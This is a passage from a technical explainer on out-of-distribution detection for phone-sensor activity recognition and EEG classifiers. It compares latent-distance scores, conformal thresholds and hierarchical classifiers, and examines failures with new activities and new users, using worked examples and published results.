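Something similar may have happened with brain recordings. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.321 and 0.252 on two datasets after removing frequencies below 4 Hz, so the Mahalanobis score usually rated the filtered recordings as more familiar than the originals. Filtering removes part of the signal, which could shorten the feature vectors, but other explanations are possible.

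Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before any other step:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

Normalising a feature vector divides it by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The detector then computes the class means, covariance and distances from the normalised vectors. Normalising lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, and detection improved for 41 of the classifiers. Two of the three exceptions already had features of nearly constant length, and normalising them raised the FPR@95 by almost three points.

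Normalisation also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. In one network, a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and from 728 after it. However, normalisation discards any information in a vector's length. If a phone's encoder represents a more vigorous version of a movement by a longer vector in the same direction, the normalised detector cannot distinguish the two versions.

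### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues needs no means or covariance. Its score is the distance from the normalised new vector to the k-th closest normalised training vector:

s(z) = ‖ẑ − ẑ_(k)‖.

The distance to the kth nearest training point estimates density. If the smallest ball around the input that holds k of the n training points has this distance as its radius, the density there is about k/n divided by the ball's volume, so a larger distance means a lower density. To show that a threshold on this distance is optimal, Sun and colleagues assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly wherever familiar ones are rare. This assumption fails for a new activity that resembles walking, because its inputs lie close to familiar ones.

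The method also assumes that Euclidean distance is meaningful between nearby points and that the training data covers familiar behaviour densely enough. If the training set contains only a few windows of stair-climbing, ordinary stair-climbing can look unusual because its k-th nearest neighbour belongs to another activity. A large k makes this more likely, while a small k makes the score depend on a few stored examples. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

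Storage need not be a problem. With 1% of the ImageNet training data and k reduced to 10, the average FPR@95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% with all the data. Storing 100,000 vectors of 512 four-byte numbers on a phone takes about 205 MB, so a 1% sample would take about 2 MB.

Normalisation is essential here too. Without it, the FPR@95 on an ImageNet network was 61 points higher. Familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, which put familiar images far from one another.

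Normalising the features also complicates comparisons between scores. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 54.7% for kNN and 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, Müller and Hein measured 47.0% for kNN, 95.5% for Mahalanobis distance without normalisation and 44.5% for Mahalanobis distance with it. Nearly all of kNN's advantage on that network came from normalising the features.

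### Gaussian mixture density

A Gaussian mixture gives each class or cluster its own covariance Σ_c and a weight π_c, its share of the training data. The score is the negative log density:

s(z) = −log [ sum over c of π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) ].

Here N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) is the Gaussian density at z. The mixture can fit a tight cluster to sitting and a loose one to walking, and it adds the contributions of all clusters instead of using only the nearest. In the example, the class at (5, 0) gets equal density from both activities, so it scores as slightly more familiar under the mixture than it would by distance to one mean.

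Separate covariances remove the assumption that all classes share one, but each must be estimated from a single class's data. Seven activities with 512 features would require estimating about 919,000 variances and covariances. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a related model and found that, with full covariances, detection stopped improving at 128 dimensions. Versions that used only each feature's variance, ignoring correlations, did considerably better, especially on unseen classes similar to the known ones. Müller and Hein noted that nobody had yet made Gaussian mixtures work well on ImageNet without changing how the network was trained.

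### Using the distances to all classes

*MahaVar* (2026) extends Mahalanobis++ with information that the nearest distance leaves out. A familiar input tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances to the classes vary widely. An unfamiliar one is often moderately far from all of them. The detector normalises the features, computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class, and subtracts a multiple of the variance of those distances:

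s(z) = min over c of d_c(ẑ) − α Var_c[d_c(ẑ)].

Without the normalisation step, the class at (5, 0) in the example has squared distances of 6.25 to both means, so their variance is zero. A point at either mean has squared distances of 0 and 25, with a variance of 156. The variance term therefore helps with a class between clusters but not with the new sensor, whose squared distances of 100 and 125 also have a variance of 156.

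The theoretical argument relies on neural collapse, the regular arrangement of class means that long training produces. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, *MahaVar* lowered FPR@95 from 47.4% to 44.7% and raised AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886. The variance alone had an AUROC of only 0.60. The gain almost vanished for a network with 1,000 classes but only 768 features, too few dimensions for the full arrangement.

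The improvement is modest and depends on α, which the paper tuned on validation data containing unfamiliar images. On one network, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on that data from 0.928 to 0.893. A phone developer without recordings of new activities could not tune α this way. The paper also tests a ratio-based version that needs no α, and it did slightly better than the tuned version on the one network reported.

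### No score is best everywhere

On CIFAR-10, *MahaVar* has a lower AUROC than kNN. Maciejewski and colleagues found larger reversals with photographs of house numbers as OOD data. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, plain Euclidean distance detected 55% of the house numbers on one network and 12% on another. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation changed these rates to 14% and 37%. The networks and the familiar datasets both differed, so the comparison does not show which caused the reversal.

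Mahalanobis++ and normalised kNN are reasonable candidates for a first detector because both take little compute to fit and need no unfamiliar data, except to choose k. The relative distance is worth adding if the detector should ignore new sensors. The final choice has to be based on tests with held-out classes, people and datasets like those expected in use.

### Setting the threshold

The usual threshold is a quantile of the scores on familiar data. To get a false-alarm rate of at most q, a developer scores N familiar inputs that played no part in fitting the encoder or the detector, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

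⌈(1 − q)(N + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule for a robot controller. With 1,000 inputs and q = 1%, the threshold is the 991st score. With fewer than 99 inputs the position would be beyond the end of the list, so they cannot support a 1% threshold.

The scores used to set the threshold must be computed the same way as the scores after release. The thresholds in the four-point table use each point's own class mean, but a working detector uses the nearest mean, which occasionally belongs to the other class. Using the nearest mean lowers the Euclidean threshold from 5.15 to 4.86, so the detector now flags the class at (5, 0). The plain Mahalanobis threshold falls to about 8.8, which changes no decisions.

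Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, express the same rule as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (N + 1).

The detector flags the input if p is at most q. This rule works for any score and needs no Gaussian assumption, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that a new familiar input is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that data recorded over time generally violates this condition. Neighbouring windows from one walk would violate it, for example. The guarantee also fails for new people if the calibration data comes only from the old owner.

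Even with exchangeable data, the 1% is an average over many calibration sets. With 1,000 independent calibration inputs, the true rate for any one threshold will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. To be at least 90% sure of staying below 1%, the developer would use the 995th score instead of the 991st.

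### How many flags are right

A false-alarm rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of flags are right. That share also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If a fraction r of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a fraction t of those while flagging a fraction q of familiar inputs, then

share of flags that are right = r t / (r t + (1 − r) q).

Suppose 1% of a phone's windows are unfamiliar and the detector catches 70% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 windows, it flags 70 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 99 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 70 of the 169 flags, or 41%, are correct. That share would rise to 89% if 10% of windows were unfamiliar and fall to about 7% if only 0.1% were.

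AUROC and FPR@95 don't reflect this, because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. A stricter threshold raises the share of flags that are correct only if the detector still catches enough unfamiliar inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 88% of flags would be correct if the detector still caught 70% of unfamiliar windows, but it would probably catch fewer.

When inputs don't have to be flagged immediately, the software can control the share of false flags more directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their package, sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the tolerated share of false flags, then flags the first k inputs. In their demonstration on space shuttle data, with a tolerated share of 20%, the detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18%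 of its flags were false.

The procedure needs enough calibration data to produce small p-values. With 1,000 calibration windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For a batch of 10,000 windows and a tolerated share of 20%, at least 50 windows would have to reach that minimum before the software could flag them on that p-value alone. A run of 20 windows could go unreported even if every one scored higher than all the calibration data.

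## When a new class lands inside known clusters

Suppose the phone's owner steps into a lift. The training data contain plenty of standing but no lift rides, and the detector accepts the ride because its windows lie among the standing windows in the latent space. A stricter threshold would reject ordinary standing too. There are three possible causes, and each needs a different repair:

- The sensors record nearly the same signal for both activities.
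- The signals differ, but the encoder never learned the difference.
- The features differ, but the score gives the difference too little weight.

A single quantity, the overlap between two distributions, makes the causes comparable. Let p_known and p_new be the densities of standing windows and lift windows:

overlap = ∫ min(p_known(x), p_new(x)) dx.

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. If a detector flags a share q of standing windows and a share t of lift windows, then

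t − q ≤ 1 − overlap.

With an overlap of 0.9, a detector that raises false alarms on 1% of standing windows can catch at most 11% of lift windows. Neither encoding the signal into features nor turning the features into a score can reduce the overlap, because identical inputs always give identical outputs. The overlap stays the same or grows at each step, so the stage to fix is the one where it becomes large.

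### The sensors record nearly the same signal

*Hi-OSCAR* gives standing and riding a lift as an example of two activities that differ in meaning but barely in movement. In a lift moving at constant speed, an accelerometer measures only gravity, as it does on a still floor. The signals differ only when the lift starts and stops, so a short window from the middle of the ride looks like standing. If the phone records only acceleration and rotation, no encoder or score can tell that window from standing.

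An air pressure sensor might separate a moving lift from standing, because pressure falls by about 12 pascals for each metre of ascent. The dataset published with Hi-OSCAR covers 19 activities and includes air pressure, along with acceleration and rotation from the lower back and forearm. When upward lift rides were held out, the Hi-OSCAR classifier detected them with an AUROC of only 0.57, and when downward rides were held out, it reached 0.62. The pressure readings should contain the difference between a moving lift and standing, so in this dataset the encoder or the score probably lost it.

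Longer windows can also add information. With ten-second windows instead of five-second ones, the average AUROC for three held-out activities rose from 0.68 to 0.77. The network for the longer windows was also larger, which may account for part of the gain.

### The encoder never learned the difference

Li and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. They trained a small image network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) to 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. In a plot of the two main directions of the latent space, the dogs covered almost the same area as the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537.

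Photographs of cats and dogs differ enough that networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes can tell most cats from dogs. But fur and four legs are enough to separate a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so this network didn't have to learn finer differences.

Something similar can happen with movement data. For *Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors*, Boyer, Burns and Whyne (2021) recorded 20 people with a smartwatch. The known classes were shoulder exercises, and the unfamiliar data came from at least three hours of each person's everyday activity. With ten-second windows, nearest-neighbour distance on simple statistics, such as the median and variance of each signal, reached an AUROC of 0.982. The same method on features from a recurrent network reached only 0.774. The difference was clearly present in the signal, but it was either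 missing from the learned features or had little effect on the distances between them.

### The score drowns the difference

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of directions matters in two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, leaving the weights unchanged. They applied principal component analysis to familiar and unfamiliar features together, then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC.

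This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. The encoder had not changed, so its features must already have contained the information needed to detect the new classes. This figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar data both to find the directions and to choose how many to keep. It measures how much detection could improve if the new classes were known in advance.

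The gain is hard to obtain without that knowledge. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training set, relative Mahalanobis distance barely improved detection for the vision transformers and sometimes made it worse.

The chosen directions also did not transfer to other datasets. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it significantly worse on textures and nature photographs. A phone developer could likewise choose directions that help detect cycling but make the detector worse at detecting rowing.

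### Telling the causes apart

To check whether the encoder or the score lost the difference between a new activity and a known one, a developer can train a classifier on labelled frozen features and compare its results with those from latent distance, as in the encoder checks above. Training another classifier on the raw windows tests whether the sensors captured the difference at all. All three tests should use recordings of one plausible new activity and of the known activity closest to it. The table shows three invented results, all as AUROCs.

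| Classifier on raw windows | Classifier on features | Latent distance | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Nearly the same signal | Another sensor or longer windows |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.53 | The encoder lost the difference | An earlier layer or different training |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.57 | The score gives it little weight | Another score or fewer directions |

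A poor result on raw windows is not conclusive, because the classifier may have had too few examples. Repeating the test with simple statistics like those of Boyer and colleagues is an easy check.

The comparison has to use the closest known activity rather than all familiar data at once. Suppose standing makes up 20% of familiar windows, and a classifier can't separate lift rides from standing at all but separates them perfectly from every other familiar activity. Its AUROC is 0.5 against standing alone, but 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 against all familiar data.

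Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. If lift windows lie in the tight standing cluster and every other familiar activity is more spread out, the lift windows may have smaller distances than all the windows from those other activities. The AUROC is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An AUROC far below 0.5 can therefore mean that the new class has landed in an unusually compact part of the familiar data.

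The recordings should also differ only in the activity. *Classifying falls using out-of-distribution detection in human activity recognition* describes a network trained on six activities and tested on jogging, which was absent from its training data. The score was the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly across the classes. The score distributions for jogging and the known activities had an overlap of 0.82, so no threshold could detect jogging at a rate more than 18 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Combining networks trained on windows of different lengths reduced the overlap to 0.29.

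The paper attributes the remaining overlap to the similarity between jogging and the known activities. However, the jogging data came from a different dataset with different people, so the ensemble may have responded partly to those changes. The result shows that the signals differed, but not how much of the difference was due to jogging.

### Why clustering cures none of them

Balditsyn and colleagues used more k-means clusters than activities, so it is natural to ask whether still more would separate a new activity. K-means chooses its centres to minimise

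J = Σ_i ‖z_i − m_a(i)‖²,

where z_i is a training vector and m_a(i) is the centre nearest to it. The sum measures only the spread of training vectors around their centres. A new class has no training vectors, so J has no term that keeps space free for it, either between clusters or inside them.

Running k-means on a frozen encoder moves the cluster centres but does not change the features, so it cannot recover information that the sensors or the encoder lost. It also does not identify which directions matter for a new class, because its objective, J, weights every direction equally.

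Adding centres sometimes helps because a new class happens to fall in a gap between familiar clusters. Suppose walking windows lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2 when the phone is in a pocket, and at 8, 9 and 10 when it is on the arm. One centre at 5 gives J = 100, while centres at 1 and 9 give J = 4. The second centre raises the distance of a new activity at 5 from 0 to 4. The largest familiar distance is now 1, so the detector can flag the new activity. But a new activity at 1 now sits exactly on a centre, so the detector would miss it.

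Training the encoder to minimise J as well would not solve the problem. The encoder could bring J to zero by mapping every input to the same point, which would make detection impossible. A separate classification loss would prevent this collapse, but only for the known classes.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues conclude from their experiments that latent-space detection is fundamentally mismatched to its purpose. A detector of this kind tests whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, whereas the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. They argue that better scores or larger networks will not remove this mismatch.

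By Bayes' rule, ranking inputs by their probability of being unfamiliar requires the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar data. Latent distance can at best estimate p(x). The numerator depends on the new classes, and the training data contain no information about them.

In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring values by their distance from 0, which ranks them by the true density of familiar values, gives an AUROC of 0.855. A deliberately wrong model centred far below zero detects unfamiliar values better, with an AUROC of 0.921, because it scores higher values as more unusual.

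Li and colleagues found the same effect in a real latent space. They gradually replaced the covariance in the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did, the model's fit to familiar ImageNet features steadily worsened, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

The one-dimensional example also gives a reason to use ordinary distance. If the new class has mean −2 instead of 2, distance from 0 still has an AUROC of 0.855, but the wrong model's AUROC falls to 0.079. A developer who does not know where new classes will appear may reasonably accept slightly worse detection in one direction to avoid failing completely in the other.

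#### What the linear oracle can prove

Li and colleagues estimated the best possible detector by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. They then tested it on held-out images. On difficult datasets, the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. They call the shortfall from an AUROC of 1 irreducible, meaning that no detector using those features could remove it.

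This inference is too strong, because the oracle bounds only linear separation. If familiar features lie at −5 and 5 on a line and a new class lies at 0, every linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance to the nearest familiar point separates the groups perfectly. Linear separation is often easier in hundreds of dimensions, so such cases may be uncommon in practice, but the oracle's error is still an estimate, not a lower limit. A nonlinear oracle would be a better test. The experiment also used only the features just before the last layer, so it didn't test the information in earlier layers.

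For the largest network Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. A detector with an AUROC near 0.95 could be useful for many purposes. The larger practical problem is that the best existing score did far worse than the oracle. Much of that gap closed when they chose the directions using unfamiliar data.

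#### Whether another question is easier to answer

An alternative is to give the classifier an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

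Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uncertain outputs on a set of outside images, improved detection on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside images. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently collected images of known classes.

Latent distance is not guaranteed to detect new classes, but the alternatives also depend on assumptions about which classes will appear. A phone developer can record the activities that owners are most likely to take up and train a detector for those. For activities nobody anticipated, the developer still needs a general score and has to estimate its accuracy by testing it on many held-out classes.

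### Brain recordings with one class left out

Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on EEG in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*. Brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) turn brain signals into commands for a device. The three datasets have 9, 12 and 62 participants, who performed or imagined four actions, such as moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue.

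For each participant, Mulder and colleagues held out each of the four actions in turn, trained a network on the other three, and tested whether it could detect the held-out action. Because they trained and tested each network on the same person's data, the results isolate the effect of a new class from that of a new person.

The comparison covers seven scores. The deep ensemble combines five networks. DDU fits a Gaussian to each class in the latent space, and DUQ learns how similar an input is to each class centre. The table gives the median AUROC on each dataset. The last column gives the rank correlation between AUROC and classification performance, with the datasets in the same order.

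| Score | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 | Correlation with classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 | 0.557, 0.425, 0.830 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 | 0.586, 0.380, 0.746 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 | 0.584, 0.367, 0.771 |
| Energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 | 0.563, 0.353, 0.755 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 | 0.409, 0.232, 0.618 |
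| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 | 0.052, 0.077, −0.053 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 | 0.185, 0.051, none found |

Most of these results are close to chance. The nearest-neighbour score had an advantage, because Mulder and colleagues chose k using the first participant's held-out classes and then excluded that participant from the test. Even so, its AUROCs on Schirrmeister2017 had a median of 0.499 and an interquartile range of 0.357, so it often rated the unseen action as more familiar than the known ones.

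Dropout did much better on the same dataset with the same kind of network. The networks therefore held some information about the new class that nearest-neighbour distance did not capture, which suggests that the score was at least part of the problem. In Balditsyn and colleagues' study, dropout had a detection rate of only 21% for running, but the results are not directly comparable because that figure comes from a single strict threshold and the results here are AUROCs.

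Detection also depended on which action was held out. On Stieger2021, rest and moving both hands were easier to detect than moving only the left or right hand. Mulder and colleagues suggest that left-hand and right-hand movements produce roughly mirrored signals on the scalp, whereas moving both hands produces more activity and rest produces little. On Schirrmeister2017, dropout detected hand movements better than the other actions and DDU detected them worse, so which actions are hard to detect may depend on the score.

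### Does a better classifier detect new classes better?

If the encoder's features are the problem, training a better classifier might be enough. Vaze and colleagues argued this for image classifiers in 2022, and some later work supports it. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models using softmax confidence. Among models of low to moderate accuracy, detection improved almost linearly with accuracy.

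Above about 75% accuracy, the relationship was weaker and the pretraining data mattered more. The best results on ImageNet-OOD came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Those models had probably been trained on the supposedly new classes, so their results are weak evidence of how well models detect unfamiliar ones.

The correlations in the EEG study are substantial for five of the seven scores, and Mulder and colleagues conclude that detection will improve as classifiers do. But they compared different people and different sets of actions. Someone with unusually clear brain signals would do well on both tasks, even if improving the classifier for a given person did not improve detection. The relationship also does not hold between datasets. Classification was best on Schirrmeister2017, but softmax confidence, energy and nearest-neighbour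 distance all detected new classes better on Stieger2021.

DDU and DUQ showed no clear relationship with classification on any dataset. This isn't true of all density scores, since energy, which Mulder and colleagues also class as one, had strong correlations. DDU may have failed because it estimates a separate covariance for each class, and each class in BNCI2014 had only about 108 training examples.

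Boyer and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because they used nearest neighbours both to classify known activities and to detect new ones, and changed only the features. The table gives results for ten-second windows on three datasets, with features from a recurrent network (CRNN) and a purely convolutional one (FCN).

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for new classes |
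|---|---|---|---|
| MHEALTH | Simple statistics | 87.1% | 0.898 |
| MHEALTH | CRNN | 92.7% | 0.837 |
| MHEALTH | FCN | 93.1% | 0.891 |
| SPARS | Simple statistics | 82.2% | 0.934 |
| SPARS | CRNN | 75.6% | 0.877 |
| SPARS | FCN | 92.1% | 0.978 |
| SPARS9x | Simple statistics | 97.7% | 0.982 |
| SPARS9x | CRNN | 94.8% | 0.774 |
| SPARS9x | FCN | 99.4% | 0.965 |

Switching from simple statistics to learned features moved accuracy and AUROC in the same direction in three of six cases and in opposite directions in the other three. Some of the differences are small. The test was also easier than a real deployment, because Boyer and colleagues generally kept activities that a classifier confuses with each other among the known classes.

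Accuracy on known classes also does not predict which new classes will be hard to detect. In *Hi-OSCAR*, the F1 score on known activities stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 whichever activity was held out, while the AUROC for the held-out activity ranged from 0.295 to 0.898. Higher accuracy is most likely to help when it comes from features that capture more of the signal, but it cannot make up for a missing sensor or ensure that a distance score uses the right directions in the latent space.

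### Arranging known activities in a hierarchy

The Hi-OSCAR classifier replaces the flat list of activities with a tree, which it builds and uses in five steps:

1. Train the encoder briefly on the known activities and compute the centre of each activity in the latent space.
2. Merge the two closest centres into a group, and repeat until a single group contains everything. Each merge becomes a two-way branch.
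3. Train the network to choose the correct side at every branch on the way to the true activity. At all other branches, train it to give each side a probability of 0.5.
4. For a new window, multiply the probabilities along the path to each activity and choose the activity with the highest product.
5. Compute the entropy at each branch on that path. The average is the OOD score.

Unlike k-means, the third step uses every known activity as an unfamiliar example for other parts of the tree. For instance, the branch between car and train learns from walking windows to favor neither side when an input belongs to neither. However, these examples still come from known activities, and no training term covers the space next to walking, where a new kind of walk might fall.

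Averaging the entropy may also weaken the score for the hardest cases. Suppose a lift window follows a path with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55. The last branch is close to an even split, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, but the first two have only 0.29 and 0.47, so the average is 0.58. A new activity that closely resembles a known one will often raise the entropy only near the end of the path, and averaging over a deeper tree dilutes that increase further.

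*Hi-OSCAR* compares its method with nearest-neighbour distance and with OpenNet, which trains the network to form compact, well-separated classes. All three use the same encoder architecture, but OpenNet and Hi-OSCAR train it with different losses. The fourth row uses a second dataset, OPPORTUNITY, in which the unfamiliar data are periods without a defined activity.

| Held-out data | Hi-OSCAR | OpenNet | Nearest neighbour |
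|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging a heavy bag | 0.898 | 0.631 | 0.693 |
| Riding a tram | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.465 |
| Running | 0.295 | 0.731 | 0.614 |
| No defined activity | 0.820 | 0.538 | 0.456 |

Hi-OSCAR's AUROC averages 0.66 over all 19 activities. It is high for cycling (0.887) and standing (0.865), but close to chance for walking (0.524) and punching (0.503). The good result for standing is surprising because lift rides, which resemble standing, are so hard to detect. When standing is held out, a standing window may resemble upward and downward lift rides about equally, which would split the classifier's confidence between them. When a lift ride is held out, standing is still a known class and a close match, so the classifier can give the wrong label with high confidence.

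Running was the hardest activity here, although Balditsyn and colleagues had chosen it as an easy one. One possible reason, based on the recording instructions, is that participants sometimes ran up or down the stairs, so the known stair classes already contained running movements. Participants also walked on escalators, which may explain the poor result for walking. OpenNet's AUROC of 0.731 shows that the sensors recorded a difference between running and the known activities, so Hi-OSCAR's encoder or score must have lost it.

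Another experiment supports the idea that similar known classes cause much of the difficulty. Standing, walking and upward lift rides had AUROCs of 0.865, 0.524 and 0.572 when each was held out alone, and a combined AUROC of 0.829 when all three were held out together. Removing similar activities from training seems to make an activity easier to detect, although standing, the easiest to detect alone, may have supplied a large share of the windows in the combined test.

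Further tests on tram, cycling and sitting separate the tree's contribution from that of pretraining the encoder on a large collection of unlabelled wearable data.

| Pretrained encoder | Hierarchy | Average AUROC | F1 on known activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.578 | 0.658 |
| No | Yes | 0.554 | 0.686 |
| Yes | No | 0.683 | 0.833 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.774 | 0.830 |

The hierarchy improved only detection, and only when the encoder was pretrained. Pretraining improved both detection and classification, but the 700,000 person-days of ordinary life used for it almost certainly include sitting and cycling, so the encoder was probably trained on unlabelled examples of the held-out activities. Pretraining might help less with a movement that is rare in everyday life.

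The tree also has to group activities by how similar their sensor signals are. A version based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, had an average AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.774 for the one built from latent features. It is impossible to tell from the meanings of "standing" and "elevator" that the two activities produce similar signals.

Even when the classifier cannot identify an activity, it can use the tree to give a partial answer. It stops at the first branch where the entropy exceeds a threshold and returns the group above it. For someone kicking a ball, the phone could record "similar to cycling or running". On average, the returned group was closest to the activity's true place in the tree when the threshold was the 85th percentile of the entropies for familiar data. For running, the classifier usually chose a very similar activity, so a fitness log would have the wrong label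 but roughly the right kind of movement.

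## When a new person performs known activities

Two people who walk down the same street with the same phone produce different signals. One takes shorter steps, while the other is taller and keeps the phone in a loose jacket pocket. Ye and Wang (2024), in *Cross-user activity recognition via temporal relation optimal transport*, list walking pace, sensor type and the sensor's position on the body among the causes. They add that a change in health can alter one person's walk.

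If the encoder keeps any of this information, each person gets a region of their own within each class. A simple model of a feature vector is

z = μ_c + b_ic + e,

where μ_c is the average for activity c over all people, b_ic is person i's offset from that average, and e varies from window to window. If the new owner's walk and the old owner's run both lie 3 units from the nearest walking cluster, they get the same distance score.

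### How a 1% false-alarm rate becomes 28%

Suppose only one direction of the latent space matters. The clusters fit the training people, and each person's windows spread around that person's centre with a standard deviation of 1. The developer splits the windows at random, so the validation windows come from the same people as the training windows. The developer sets the threshold at 2.58 units from the centre, a distance that includes 99% of the validation windows.

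If a new person's walking is centred 2 units from the nearest cluster, a window only has to deviate by another 0.58 in the same direction to cross the threshold, which happens 28% of the time. At one window every five seconds, that makes about 200 false alarms in an hour of walking instead of 7.

| Distance from the new person's centre to the nearest cluster | Familiar activity flagged |
|---|---|
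| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 92% |

In a real latent space, noise in many other directions also adds to the distance, so an offset of 2 in a single direction would matter less. But a person's offset probably has components in several directions too. Balditsyn and colleagues' study held out only one person, which is too few to tell where most people would fall in this table.

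### Flagging good predictions and accepting bad ones

The detector's flags would be tolerable if they fell on the windows that the classifier gets wrong, but they may not. Suppose the clusters for walking and stair-climbing lie at 0 and 5, the classifier picks the nearer cluster, and the detector flags windows far from both. A new person moves more gently, which shifts both activities by −4. Walking then lands at −4, where it is classified correctly but flagged. Stair-climbing lands at 1, where it is misclassified as walking and not flagged.

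The new person's walking is centred at −4. The classifier labels it correctly every time, but the detector flags 92% of it. Their stair-climbing is centred at 1, close to the old walking cluster. The classifier labels 93% of it as walking, and the detector accepts almost all of it. No threshold can fix this, because the misclassified windows lie closer to a cluster than the correctly classified ones. Whether flagging the walking is an error depends on what the detector is meant to detect, but if it is meant to catch misclassifications, accepting the misclassified stair-climbing is a failure.

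*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* reports both errors in a small experiment in which nine people imagined moving their left or right hand. The classifier and the detectors were trained on one person's first session, then tested on that person's second session and on data from the other eight people.

The best detector, Signal in the Noise, uses a generative model to turn each recording back into noise, then checks whether the noise looks Gaussian. It separated the training person from all eight others. The classifier's accuracy fell considerably for six of them, but it was higher for the other two than for the training person, so rejecting those two would have discarded good predictions. Softmax confidence was highest for the same two people, which was useful, but it was third highest for someone on whom the classifier did worse than chance.

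Neither score is a distance in the classifier's latent space, and training on one person is an extreme case. Still, the experiment directly shows that how unfamiliar a person's data is can fail to match how often the classifier gets that person's activities wrong.

Wagh, Wei and colleagues (2022) found a similar mismatch in hospital EEGs. In *Evaluating Latent Space Robustness and Uncertainty of EEG-ML Models*, they trained encoders on recordings from one hospital and tested them on recordings from another. For the encoder trained to separate normal from abnormal EEGs, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.72. Agreement between Monte Carlo dropout passes fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, so a detector relying on it would have missed the problem.

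Wagh and colleagues also measured how well original and altered recordings mixed in the latent space, by connecting neighbouring points and counting the connections that joined an original recording to an altered one. About half of the connections did so when no alteration had been applied. None did when strong noise was added to the signal, but the same classifier still had an AUC of 0.86. A latent-distance detector could have rejected all of the noisy recordings, including the many that the classifier still got right.

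The study does not isolate the effect of new people. The second hospital had different patients but probably also different equipment, and the test with added noise used the same patients.

### How much accuracy varies between people

Activity recognisers do much better on some people than on others. In *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) divided the people in each of three activity datasets into four groups and tested each group with a model that had not trained on it. They also trained models on a single person and tested them on others. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way.

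| Dataset | New group, average | New group, range | Trained on one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSADS | 80.3% | 71.0–87.8% | 51.3% |
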